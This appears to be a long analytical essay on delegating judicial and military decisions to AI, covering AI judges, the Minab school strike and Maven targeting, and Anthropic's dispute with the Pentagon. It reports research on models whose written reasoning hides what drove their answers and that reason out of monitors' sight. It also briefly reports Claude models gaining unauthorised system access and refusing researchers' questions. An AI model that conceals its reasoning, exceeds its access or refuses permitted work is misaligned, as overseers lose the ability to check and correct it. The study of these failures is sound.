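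The car accident case gives little support to this defence of judges. If they had departed from the law to avoid injustice, we would expect the more sympathetic party to have gained, but neither party did. The judges may have thought one state's law better than the other's, which the design cannot rule out because the Wyoming rule and the South Dakota standard differ in content as well as in strictness. But University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, adds that the judges sometimes made plain factual or legal errors, which cannot be defended as wisdom.

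Norton describes a middle course for cases where the law compels a bad result. She will "hold my nose and do it", but she may add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, or urge the appeals court to reconsider. The parties get the ruling the law led them to expect, and the higher court learns that the rule works badly. A model could write the same footnote if prompted. Susienka would reply that this misses the purpose. She quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that every statement of what the law requires in a free society also raises the question of whether to follow it. Judges who must apply a harsh law to the person in front of them have a reason to keep asking that question.

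Many legal questions are also less clear-cut than a choice between two states. Courts often ask what a "reasonable person" would have done. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots' judgements were close to those of humans in some areas but showed worrying trends.

### Plausible reasons and faithful ones

Models can write legal reasoning that satisfies experts. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) reports that 16 professors answered 40 questions about contract law and then compared answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. The answers were written for students and were not rulings.

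A model's prose can still be better than the reasoning behind it. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that fluent text conceals how far models fall short of what legitimate legal interpretation requires. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had lawyers write 500 realistic questions, each with 10 to 30 weighted criteria for a good answer. On the hardest half of the questions, the best of 20 models scored 0.37 out of 1, and models often reached correct conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning. Those scores are a year old, and newer models were already doing better than older ones. But even a full score would show only that the stated reasons were good, not that the model reached its conclusions because of them.

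Readers cannot tell from a model's written reasons alone whether they are faithful, meaning that they state what affected the decision, or merely plausible, so researchers test this by experiment. For example, they might have a model choose sentences for 1,000 burglary files, then repeat the task with only the defendant's neighbourhood changed. If the sentence changes in 200 files by more than it varies when the model repeats an unchanged file, the neighbourhood affected those sentences. If the written reasons mention the neighbourhood in 50 of those 200 files, they are faithful about it 25% of the time.

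Turpin and colleagues used this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They found that early chatbots gave answers in line with social stereotypes and justified them with other facts from the story. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. In these cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1.

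The test can only detect influences that somebody thinks to vary. A model whose judgments stay the same when the defendant's neighbourhood, race or sex is changed might still respond to the defendant's spelling.

Both studies used models that are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A model that can solve a problem only by writing out the steps has to use those steps, but if it can reach the answer without them, the text may have played no part. So a stronger model's written reasoning can be weaker evidence of how it decided, even as its rulings get more accurate.

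### The same test for judges

Spamann and Klöhn had in effect already run this test on judges. When they changed the defendant's characteristics, the rulings changed too, but the judges' written reasons never mentioned those characteristics. The reasons focused on the precedent, which had no detectable effect on the rulings, and on other legal and policy points. This doesn't necessarily mean that any of the judges lied. They may not have known what influenced them, and because each judge decided only one version of the case, the experiment can't identify which of them would have ruled differently on another version.

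GPT-4o's stated reasons about sympathy were therefore more faithful than the judges'. It dismissed the defendant's character as irrelevant, and his character did not affect its rulings, but this is only one factor in one case. Posner raises a more general difficulty in his lecture. Developers train models on judicial opinions, which give the "official story" of how judges decide, so a model learns to write the reasons that judges publish, whether or not those reasons explain the judges' decisions or its own.

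Faithfulness may be too much to ask on a pure point of law, since anyone can check the argument regardless of who wrote it or why. Appeals courts mostly consider whether the stated reasons support the ruling, not what went through the judge's head. That standard seems less convincing for sentencing, where the same paragraph about a serious offence and a long record could support three years or five. The defendant needs to know what decided between them, because if it was his race, the sentence is unlawful however good the stated reasons are.

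One advantage of a model is that a defendant who suspects his neighbourhood counted against him could have it decide his case again 1,000 times with a different address, which he could not ask of a judge. The court would have to keep the exact version it had used and let his lawyer run it, which a company that treats its product as a trade secret may resist, as Northpointe did. With that access, a model could be easier to check than a judge, though the evidence would come from the experiment rather than from the model's written reasons.

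### Fairness in a robot court

Defendants also care about how a court treats them. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), the legal scholars Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia described legal proceedings to members of the public and asked how fair the proceedings were. The descriptions varied in whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the affected person got a hearing, and whether people could understand the decision.

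Participants considered the human-led proceedings fairer. A hearing and an understandable decision each narrowed the gap, and an AI judge that offered both could be rated about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. This comparison favors the AI, because a court could also give people a hearing before a human judge. Still, it suggests that much of what people find lacking in AI judges is ordinary good procedure. A court with a backlog of minor cases might reasonably prefer a quick AI hearing to a human decision made without one.

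Participants could tell whether they understood the decision but not whether the explanation was faithful, so these ratings cannot show that an explanation is good. A fluent rationalisation would probably have closed the gap just as well. Similarly, a hearing before a machine could feel respectful even if no one had listened.

### Susienka's dignity argument

That possibility is close to Susienka's main concern. She thinks that even if a model and a judge would both give a defendant six years, for the same good reasons, he loses something if the model decides. Following the philosopher Stephen Darwall, she calls it recognition respect, which people can claim simply because they are human moral agents. A judge shows it by endorsing this sentence for this person, aware of what it will do to his life. An official who merely passes on a model's output does not show it. Using AI judges for everyone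 would treat people alike, but in her view nobody would have recognised them as equals.

Susienka doubts that AI could ever do this, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability. Even if it could, it would lack the particular duties a judge has to a defendant. Like Loomis, she objects to predictions based on other people's records. Her claim that such predictions give no information about an individual case goes too far, since a 30% risk of a new arrest is still information about a defendant.

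Human courts pose a harder problem for Susienka. Judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study generally held video hearings of less than five minutes. If recognition depends on what the judge thinks and feels, many defendants don't get it now, and nobody can check who does. If the judge's office and signature are enough, then a judge who approves a model's draft also gives the defendant recognition. Susienka would reject the second option because she expects that people with the power to override an AI would seldom use it and would mainly be there to take the blame. Her argument therefore also counts against hurried human judges, and a court that took it seriously would have to give them more time.

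She concedes that someone who has suffered repeated bias from human courts might prefer an AI judge, and she would not rule that out. Recognition therefore looks like a claim the defendant can waive. But he cannot consent on other citizens' behalf to the other loss she describes, which is that they get out of the habit of taking responsibility for how their society punishes people.

Dignity may be a fourth ground for choosing who decides, next to accuracy, reasoning and responsibility, but it is hard to separate fully from responsibility. A judge who signs a stack of sentences without reading them is responsible, since people can fairly blame her for every one, but she has not recognised any of the defendants. It is hard to construct a case of recognition without responsibility, because a defendant can fairly ask a judge who weighs and endorses his sentence to answer for it. The recognition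 that dignity calls for therefore seems to require responsibility and to add a demand about how the judge decides. Kim's account of expertise already counts such demands as part of responsibility.

It is therefore simplest to treat Susienka's argument as being about a stricter kind of responsibility that judges, doctors and others with duties of care have. This stricter kind still makes a practical difference. A legislature could deal with some responsibility gaps by making a named official answer for every sentence imposed by an AI, but on her view this would not make the defendant any better off.

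### What courts allow in 2026

Rules for courts mostly allow AI to assist judges but reserve the decision for a person. China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI may not decide cases in place of judges. Guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them personally responsible for anything issued in their name. Interim guidance issued for the US federal courts in July 2025 allows the use of AI but cautions against delegating core judicial functions to it, including deciding cases. The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help judges interpret facts and apply the law, and its preamble says that a human must make the final decision.

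According to the University of Chicago Law School, surveys suggest that most American federal judges use AI in some way. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) describes judicial uses of AI in Brazil, China and the United States that extend to core judicial functions. Lord Justice Colin Birss of the English Court of Appeal said in September 2023 that he had used generative AI to help draft opinions (Avery, 2026).

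One fairly harmless use of a language model came in a criminal appeal in Washington, D.C. A woman had left her dog in a parked car for over an hour on a 98-degree day, with the windows cracked open. The appeals court reversed her conviction for animal cruelty, partly because the prosecution had not proved how hot the car was. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Judge Uses ChatGPT* (2025) recounts that one judge consulted ChatGPT on whether the danger was common knowledge. He disclosed this in a dissent, so his colleagues and the public could see the answer and dispute it.

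Higher courts have become warier of less visible uses of AI. In February 2026 a federal appeals court commented on a trial judge who had told a newspaper that he used AI in an election-law case. The court quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Martin (2026) considers judges' current options unsatisfactory and proposes a secure system, run by the judiciary, where judges could test the leading models.

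Drafting is the most difficult use to regulate. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines an arrangement in which a model helps write the opinion while the judge keeps ultimate control and responsibility. This arrangement satisfies the rules, but it can weaken the reasons given for a ruling. If a judge decides on a five-year sentence and then has a model write the justification, the text cannot record why she chose five years. Judges who write their own opinions sometimes find that an argument fails when they write it out, and change the ruling. But a model will usually produce a respectable opinion for either side. A judge who wants to test her reasoning could ask the model for the best opinion against her ruling and see whether she can answer it.

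## The strike on the school in Minab and AI-assisted targeting

Armies, like courts, mostly let AI assist and reserve the final decision for a person. American forces were following such a process on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, when they destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The strike mainly tests moral responsibility as a ground for delegation, because people reviewed the target at many stages, but it is hard to find one who had enough knowledge and control to deserve the blame. The case also bears on accuracy, because the targeting software seems to have worked as designed but relied on a false record, and on trust, because some officers counted on the software for a check it did not perform.

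### What the investigations have found

The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. The fullest account of them is by Bloomberg reporters, in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They interviewed unnamed officials involved in the inquiry, who said they were limited in what they could share. The other main account comes from the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts that the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022. The two accounts are not fully independent, because the mission relied partly on press reports about the Pentagon's preliminary findings, according to MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians*.

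In both accounts, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school. The mission concluded that the building was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor the attack on the Revolutionary Guard naval complex next door explains the damage. President Trump at first blamed Iran. The White House dismissed the mission's report, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

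Counts of the dead range from 156 to 180. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren. The UN mission counted 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media said 168. The Iranian Red Crescent said 175, which Reuters could not confirm, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported that Iranian officials claimed between 168 and 180 deaths, and quoted a journalist who doubted the numbers because they came only from regime sources. The mission's later figure is close to the prosecutor's, so he is unlikely to have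 exaggerated much.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that had once been part of the naval base. Military Times reports that an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images dated the wall between them to between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had its own website. Some pupils were children of Guard officers and others came from local families, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but children are civilians whatever their parents do.

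American intelligence still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. At least one analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. The correction therefore existed for almost seven years without reaching the people who chose targets.

In late February the Trump administration wanted an opening assault that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's account, reports that the collapse of negotiations left planners only days to assess and approve the targets. One team working round the clock for three days would have just over four minutes for each of 1,000 targets, and ten teams sharing the list would have about 43 minutes for each.

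To handle the volume, planners used the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that combines more than 150 data inputs, such as satellite images and drone feeds. Staff in past conflicts had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but Maven cut much of that work to minutes. The school site still had its old classification when it was entered into Maven, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day.

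Reports differ on how much a language model contributed to this process. Military Times says that Claude, made by Anthropic, ranked targets by importance inside Maven and drafted legal justifications for strikes. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says Claude had the smaller role of scanning and summarising documents. Neither report links Claude to the choice of the school.

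After Maven, a proposed target normally goes to intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders. They remained highly confident that the Minab site was military. Former officials told Albergotti that the compound was probably a "deliberate target" from a list the military had built over decades, and that people would have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. A reviewer who noticed something odd could have asked for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

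Five reviews would be strong protection against a wrong classification if they were independent. If each had a 20% chance of missing the error, all five would miss it only about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). But reviewers who look up the same database entry tend to miss the same error, so the fifth review may add little to the first. For example, a lawyer relying on that entry can correctly advise that a naval facility is a lawful target without learning that the building is a school.

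Central Command, which ran the operation, had a team of civilian-harm specialists who could have reviewed the site separately. They map who lives and works around a target, estimate how many civilians will be present and suggest less risky ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut such staff across the Pentagon by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. The officials blame both the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning.

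It is uncertain whether the full team would have saved the school. These reviews had become routine but were never mandatory. At an hour per target, ten people would have needed 100 hours each to check 1,000 targets, and they may not have had that long. But they could have started with targets close to homes, clinics and schools. One person could have checked only a small fraction of the targets.

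The UN mission describes a somewhat different mistake. It found that the US had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both accounts could be true if officers expected to find a commander at what they took for a naval facility. But poor verification and an old record call for different remedies, and only the unpublished inquiry is likely to show how much each contributed.

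### Whether people or software caused the error

Semafor editor Albergotti writes that his sources blame the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photos to build target lists. The sources say these people missed changes in the images and either missed the public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since software could have compared the images or searched the internet. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that it looked like an attack on coordinates someone had supplied, not an AI malfunction.

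The officials who described the Pentagon inquiry six months later accept that the intelligence was outdated. They also say that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data "nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

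These positions conflict less than they seem to. People created the false record and failed to correct it, and Maven then helped planners turn it into a target so quickly that they had little time to question it. The software could therefore contribute to the disaster even if it had no fault.

Faster targeting can lead to more errors even if the error rate stays the same, because it allows more strikes. Suppose one entry in every 1,000 on a target list is a civilian site. A campaign of 100 strikes would probably hit none of these sites. US forces had hit 5,500 targets by March 11, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and at that rate five or six of them would be civilian sites. Albergotti thinks automation may prove safer overall but acknowledges that it could also make deadly errors at scale.

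### How accurate Maven is

The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The figures are at least two years old, and later versions may be more accurate.

They also concern a different task. Maven placed the site on a list using a record that labelled it "military". It does not appear to have mistaken the school for a barracks in an image. An army needs to know how often the targets Maven recommends are lawful, and how that compares with lists that people compile without it. The Pentagon has published no such figure. The older method has also led to fatal errors. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification.

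An earlier raid shows how a correct detection can contribute to a wrong decision. In 2019, US special forces attacked the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) recounts that Maven spotted a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor told the radio network NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If he was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected the vehicle, and that detection led to an attack because the commander misjudged who was in it.

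Shabibi also examines Somalia, where the US introduced Maven's image recognition at an airbase in December 2017. The US had already been carrying out raids and drone strikes in Somalia for over a decade, which provides a long earlier period for comparison. He finds that civilian harm increased when AI was introduced, and he finds no evidence that AI reduced it.

This is useful evidence against the claim that better detection automatically protects civilians, but it cannot show that Maven caused the increase. The military keeps secret how many of its strikes the algorithms aided, so outsiders cannot compare strikes made with and without Maven. The Trump administration had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, which could have raised civilian deaths regardless of the software analysts used. Somalia may also be a poor guide to other wars. Colin Carroll, who managed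 Maven's integration, called it "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts such as Iraq and Afghanistan.

### Whether trust in Maven was warranted

An officer's trust in a tool is warranted if she has good evidence that it does what she trusts it to do. Some staff believed Maven would catch outdated intelligence, but nobody has produced such evidence for that belief, and Bloomberg reported that it was unclear why they held it. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government was primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but that staff often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

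This goes beyond ordinary automation bias. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment accepted bad recommendations from a system that was built to assess job candidates. Some Central Command staff seem to have believed that Maven was also doing checks that no one had assigned to it, so each reviewer could assume that the checking had happened elsewhere.

After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to rule it out. These checks have already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. This supports Albergotti's view that software could have helped. It also suggests that the officers wanted something reasonable but were wrong to think their tool already did it, which someone could easily have told them.

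A number showing the system's confidence would not have been enough. Dorsch and Deroy wanted the child welfare screener to see how reliable each score is, but that works only if the reliability figure is itself trustworthy. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong," which was also true of the people at Minab.

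Reports on Lavender, a system that helps the Israeli army identify people in Gaza as suspected militants, describe a more direct form of overreliance. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that officers approved Lavender's recommendations quickly and treated them as equivalent to human analysis. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, gives disputed figures of about 20 seconds per review, a 10% error rate and a list of 37,000 people. If all three were right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and one officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours.

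The Israeli army confirmed that Lavender exists but called the figures "baseless in fact". It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, designed to aid human analysis, not replace it. The officers are anonymous and the army has an interest in denying their claims, so the numbers remain uncertain. A shorter list or a longer review would make the consequences less severe, but a reviewer who sees only the system's output cannot check it independently, even with 200 seconds instead of 20.

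The reported error arose at different points in the two cases. Lavender's output is a judgement about who is a militant, so its error rate measures the system's accuracy. At Minab the false judgement was already in the database. If Abraham's sources are right, the officers who used Lavender knew that about one recommendation in ten was wrong and still approved them in seconds, whereas those who reviewed the Minab target may not have known of any error rate. It is easier to blame someone for accepting a known risk than for missing one that nobody had measured.

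### Reasons as a condition of responsibility

Having a person approve each target is the obvious way to keep someone responsible. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision at Minab, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans always have the final authority over what to attack. Neither statement settles whether the person who approved the strike deserves blame for it.

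The philosopher Kevin Baum and his colleagues want a human in the loop for two reasons. A person who may face blame has an incentive to be careful, and someone who has suffered a wrong should be able to demand that another person own up to it. If a system acts alone, its developers and buyers can be responsible at most indirectly, for some earlier failure such as poor testing. When many companies and officials are involved, there may be no individual who could have foreseen the harm. A human who can reject the system's recommendation is a much clearer candidate for responsibility.

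A candidate for moral responsibility must also meet a knowledge condition. People are to blame for a harm only if they knew what they were doing or were at fault for not knowing. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the vial is not to blame unless she skipped a check that would have revealed the mistake. Baum and colleagues conclude that a person who bases a decision on an opaque system's advice often needs an explanation of that advice before she can be responsible for the result.

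They think the most suitable explanations give reasons for the recommendation, and that these matter most when the person and the system disagree. Suppose hiring software ranks a Black woman last and the manager thinks she is the best candidate. He needs the software's reasons to tell whether it has found a weakness he missed or is marking her down for her race. Once he has them, he can decide which judgement to follow, and it becomes fair to blame him if he chooses badly.

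Minab shows that this condition is necessary but not sufficient. The reviewers had a reason for the recommendation, which was that the site was a Revolutionary Guard facility. The reason was relevant, easy to understand and probably a faithful account of why the site was on the list, but it was false. The reviewers and the software relied on the same record, so no disagreement prompted anyone to question the reason. The only person known to have disagreed was the 2019 analyst, whose remarks were in the other system.

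A commander needs to know the source of a reason as well as the reason itself. A commander who read "naval facility, last checked against satellite images in 2012" (the date is invented) would have had a reason to ask whether the label was out of date, which "naval facility" alone did not give. The Cove suggests procedures for Australian officers in which the operator reads out the source of the data along with the recommendation and the system's confidence. A legal officer then asks whether the target is lawful on evidence that the unit holds "independent of the AI". At Minab, answering that question strictly would have required someone to look at a recent image.

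These procedures take time, but they would also make it fairer to blame the commander. If she hears that nobody has checked a site for more than a decade and approves the strike anyway, she cannot claim that she did not know.

### Who could have known

The UN mission thinks the United States already lacks this excuse. It found that the failure to identify the school went beyond negligence, and that the US had struck "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". In the passages quoted in Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission says the US acted "wilfully", in the sense of recklessly, and committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. This finding does not mean that anyone knew the building was a school and wanted to hit it.

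Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's reasoning on war crimes. Part of the difficulty is that a state can be aware of something that none of its officers fully knows. The analyst who knew that the site had changed had no part in the strike years later, and no one has shown that the commander knew about the change. Their combined knowledge would have been enough to stop the attack. Lawfare notes that individuals may be guilty of a war crime if they acted recklessly enough. To prove that, a prosecutor would have to show what a particular person knew.

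The table sets out what different people knew or could have learned, going by the published accounts, and what they were able to change.

| Who | What they knew or could have learned | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst in 2019 | The site no longer looked like a base | The remarks in one system |
| Managers of the databases | Remarks in one system did not reach the other | The connection between them |
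| Reviewers of the target | A recent image or an internet search would show a school | Whether to ask for another look |
| The commander who approved it | How little time the reviewers had | Whether to refuse or postpone the target |
| Officials who set the pace and cut the staff | More errors would probably get through | The timetable and the number of checks |
| Palantir | Possibly, what officers expected of Maven | Its functions and its warnings to users |

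Several of those in the table may be at fault for what they did not know, though none clearly acted in bad faith. Common Dreams reports Amnesty's view that the US authorities "could, and should, have known" that the building was a school. That is the right standard for judging whether someone is to blame for their ignorance. It applies less strongly to a reviewer who was short of time than to whoever set the timetable.

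Those who set the pace would have a weak defence if they said they could not have foreseen this particular mistake. A driver who speeds through a town cannot foresee which pedestrian he will hit, but he is still to blame when he hits one. They could better argue that the missing checks might not have worked. Even so, people who greatly raise the number of strikes while removing most of the specialists in civilian harm are risking other people's lives, and they can fairly be asked to justify it. If this is right, Minab is probably not a true responsibility gap, because some people may deserve part of the blame even though it is hard to divide.

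### The moral crumple zone

A public inquiry could still misplace the blame. For example, the commander could become a "moral crumple zone". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined this term for a human operator who absorbs the blame and protects the technology and those who built it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Central Command, told a panel in March that a commander will ultimately be held responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer". This principle gives commanders a strong motive to check targets, but it is fair only if they also have the time, information and authority to do so. An American directive written for autonomous weapons, including those that select targets without human approval, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use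 of force". A signature can satisfy a rule like this on paper even when the signer had no practical way to find an error.

How well Elish's idea fits Minab depends on facts that are still secret. If the commander who approved the strike could have delayed it by a week, or asked for new images without trouble, he had real control and blaming him would not be scapegoating. If his superiors would have overruled any delay, he was closer to a moral crumple zone. The same goes for the lawyers and imagery specialists below him. On Elish's account, we would also expect someone near the controls to be made a scapegoat, but the United States has not publicly named anyone so far.

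A second way to protect the powerful is to spread blame so widely that nobody is held responsible. Blaming "humans" can do this if the humans are thousands of anonymous intelligence workers. Blaming AI can do it too, since a program cannot be held accountable and Palantir says the data was not its job. Baum and colleagues warn that when many people contribute to a harm, organisations can easily excuse themselves. In July, President Trump said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened in the strike.

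His own officials have apparently known much of the answer for months. They told Bloomberg in September that the inquiry's report had been nearly complete for some time. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) covered a plan to withhold it until after the November elections. 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news report from November 22, says the cause of the strike was still officially unexplained. The parents in Minab have no right comparable to that of an American borrower, who can find out why a bank refused a loan. The UN mission wrote to Washington three times about the strike and got no reply.

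## The two objections to fully autonomous weapons

At Minab, several people reviewed the target and someone approved it. A fully autonomous weapon would attack without that approval. The Pentagon defines such a weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). The Pentagon distinguishes these weapons from supervised ones, which an operator can watch and stop, and from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected.

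Some critics object that fully autonomous weapons are not accurate enough to be reliable, an objection that could stop applying as the technology improves. Others object that nobody could fairly be held morally responsible for what the weapons do. This objection could apply even to a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than any soldier. Trustworthy reasoning bears on both, because a commander who cannot examine how a weapon picks its targets will have more trouble predicting its mistakes and will find it easier to excuse them.

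### Anthropic's refusal

The reliability objection led to a public dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to lift all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude.

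Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on February 26, 2026, that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He conceded that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

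He objected to mass surveillance for a different reason, fearing that AI could assemble scattered records into a complete picture of anyone's life. A more accurate system would make that problem worse.

Amodei's statement gives no error rate for weapons, so outsiders could not check his claim. Some support for it came later, on July 30, when Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. None involved a weapon, but they are a reason to doubt that a similar model would stay within its orders in a war.

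The Pentagon's reply was mostly about authority. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that its concerns were "understandable", but that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. His objection has some merit, because officials answer to voters for military decisions and suppliers do not. But a company that declines to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe is not vetoing that use if the buyer can turn to another supplier. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

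It is also unclear how much the Pentagon wanted the disputed use. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. Two months later, the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg reporters obtained. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a passage stating that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

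Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated Claude as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, the day before the strike on Minab, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

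### Two courts and two statutes

The formal designation followed on March 3 under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the first law, which covers adversaries who might sabotage or subvert military systems. The Pentagon had justified the designation in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. When the evidence showed that the company cannot access a model after delivering it, the government argued instead that a future version might arrive already sabotaged. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo had emailed Amodei that they were "very close"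 to a deal. Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The second law is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. The majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But it held that building restrictions into Claude through training counts as manipulating the product, whatever the motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could then exclude any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions in good faith.

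Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but the appeals court's ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it.

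Neither court had to decide whether Claude could run a weapon reliably. The Pentagon's own concern about reliability was that soldiers might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the appeals court found this concern reasonable, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin gave those refusals little weight because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

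Anthropic feared that a weapon would attack when it should hold fire, while the Pentagon feared that a model would refuse when it should act. Training that makes one of these errors rarer can make the other more common.

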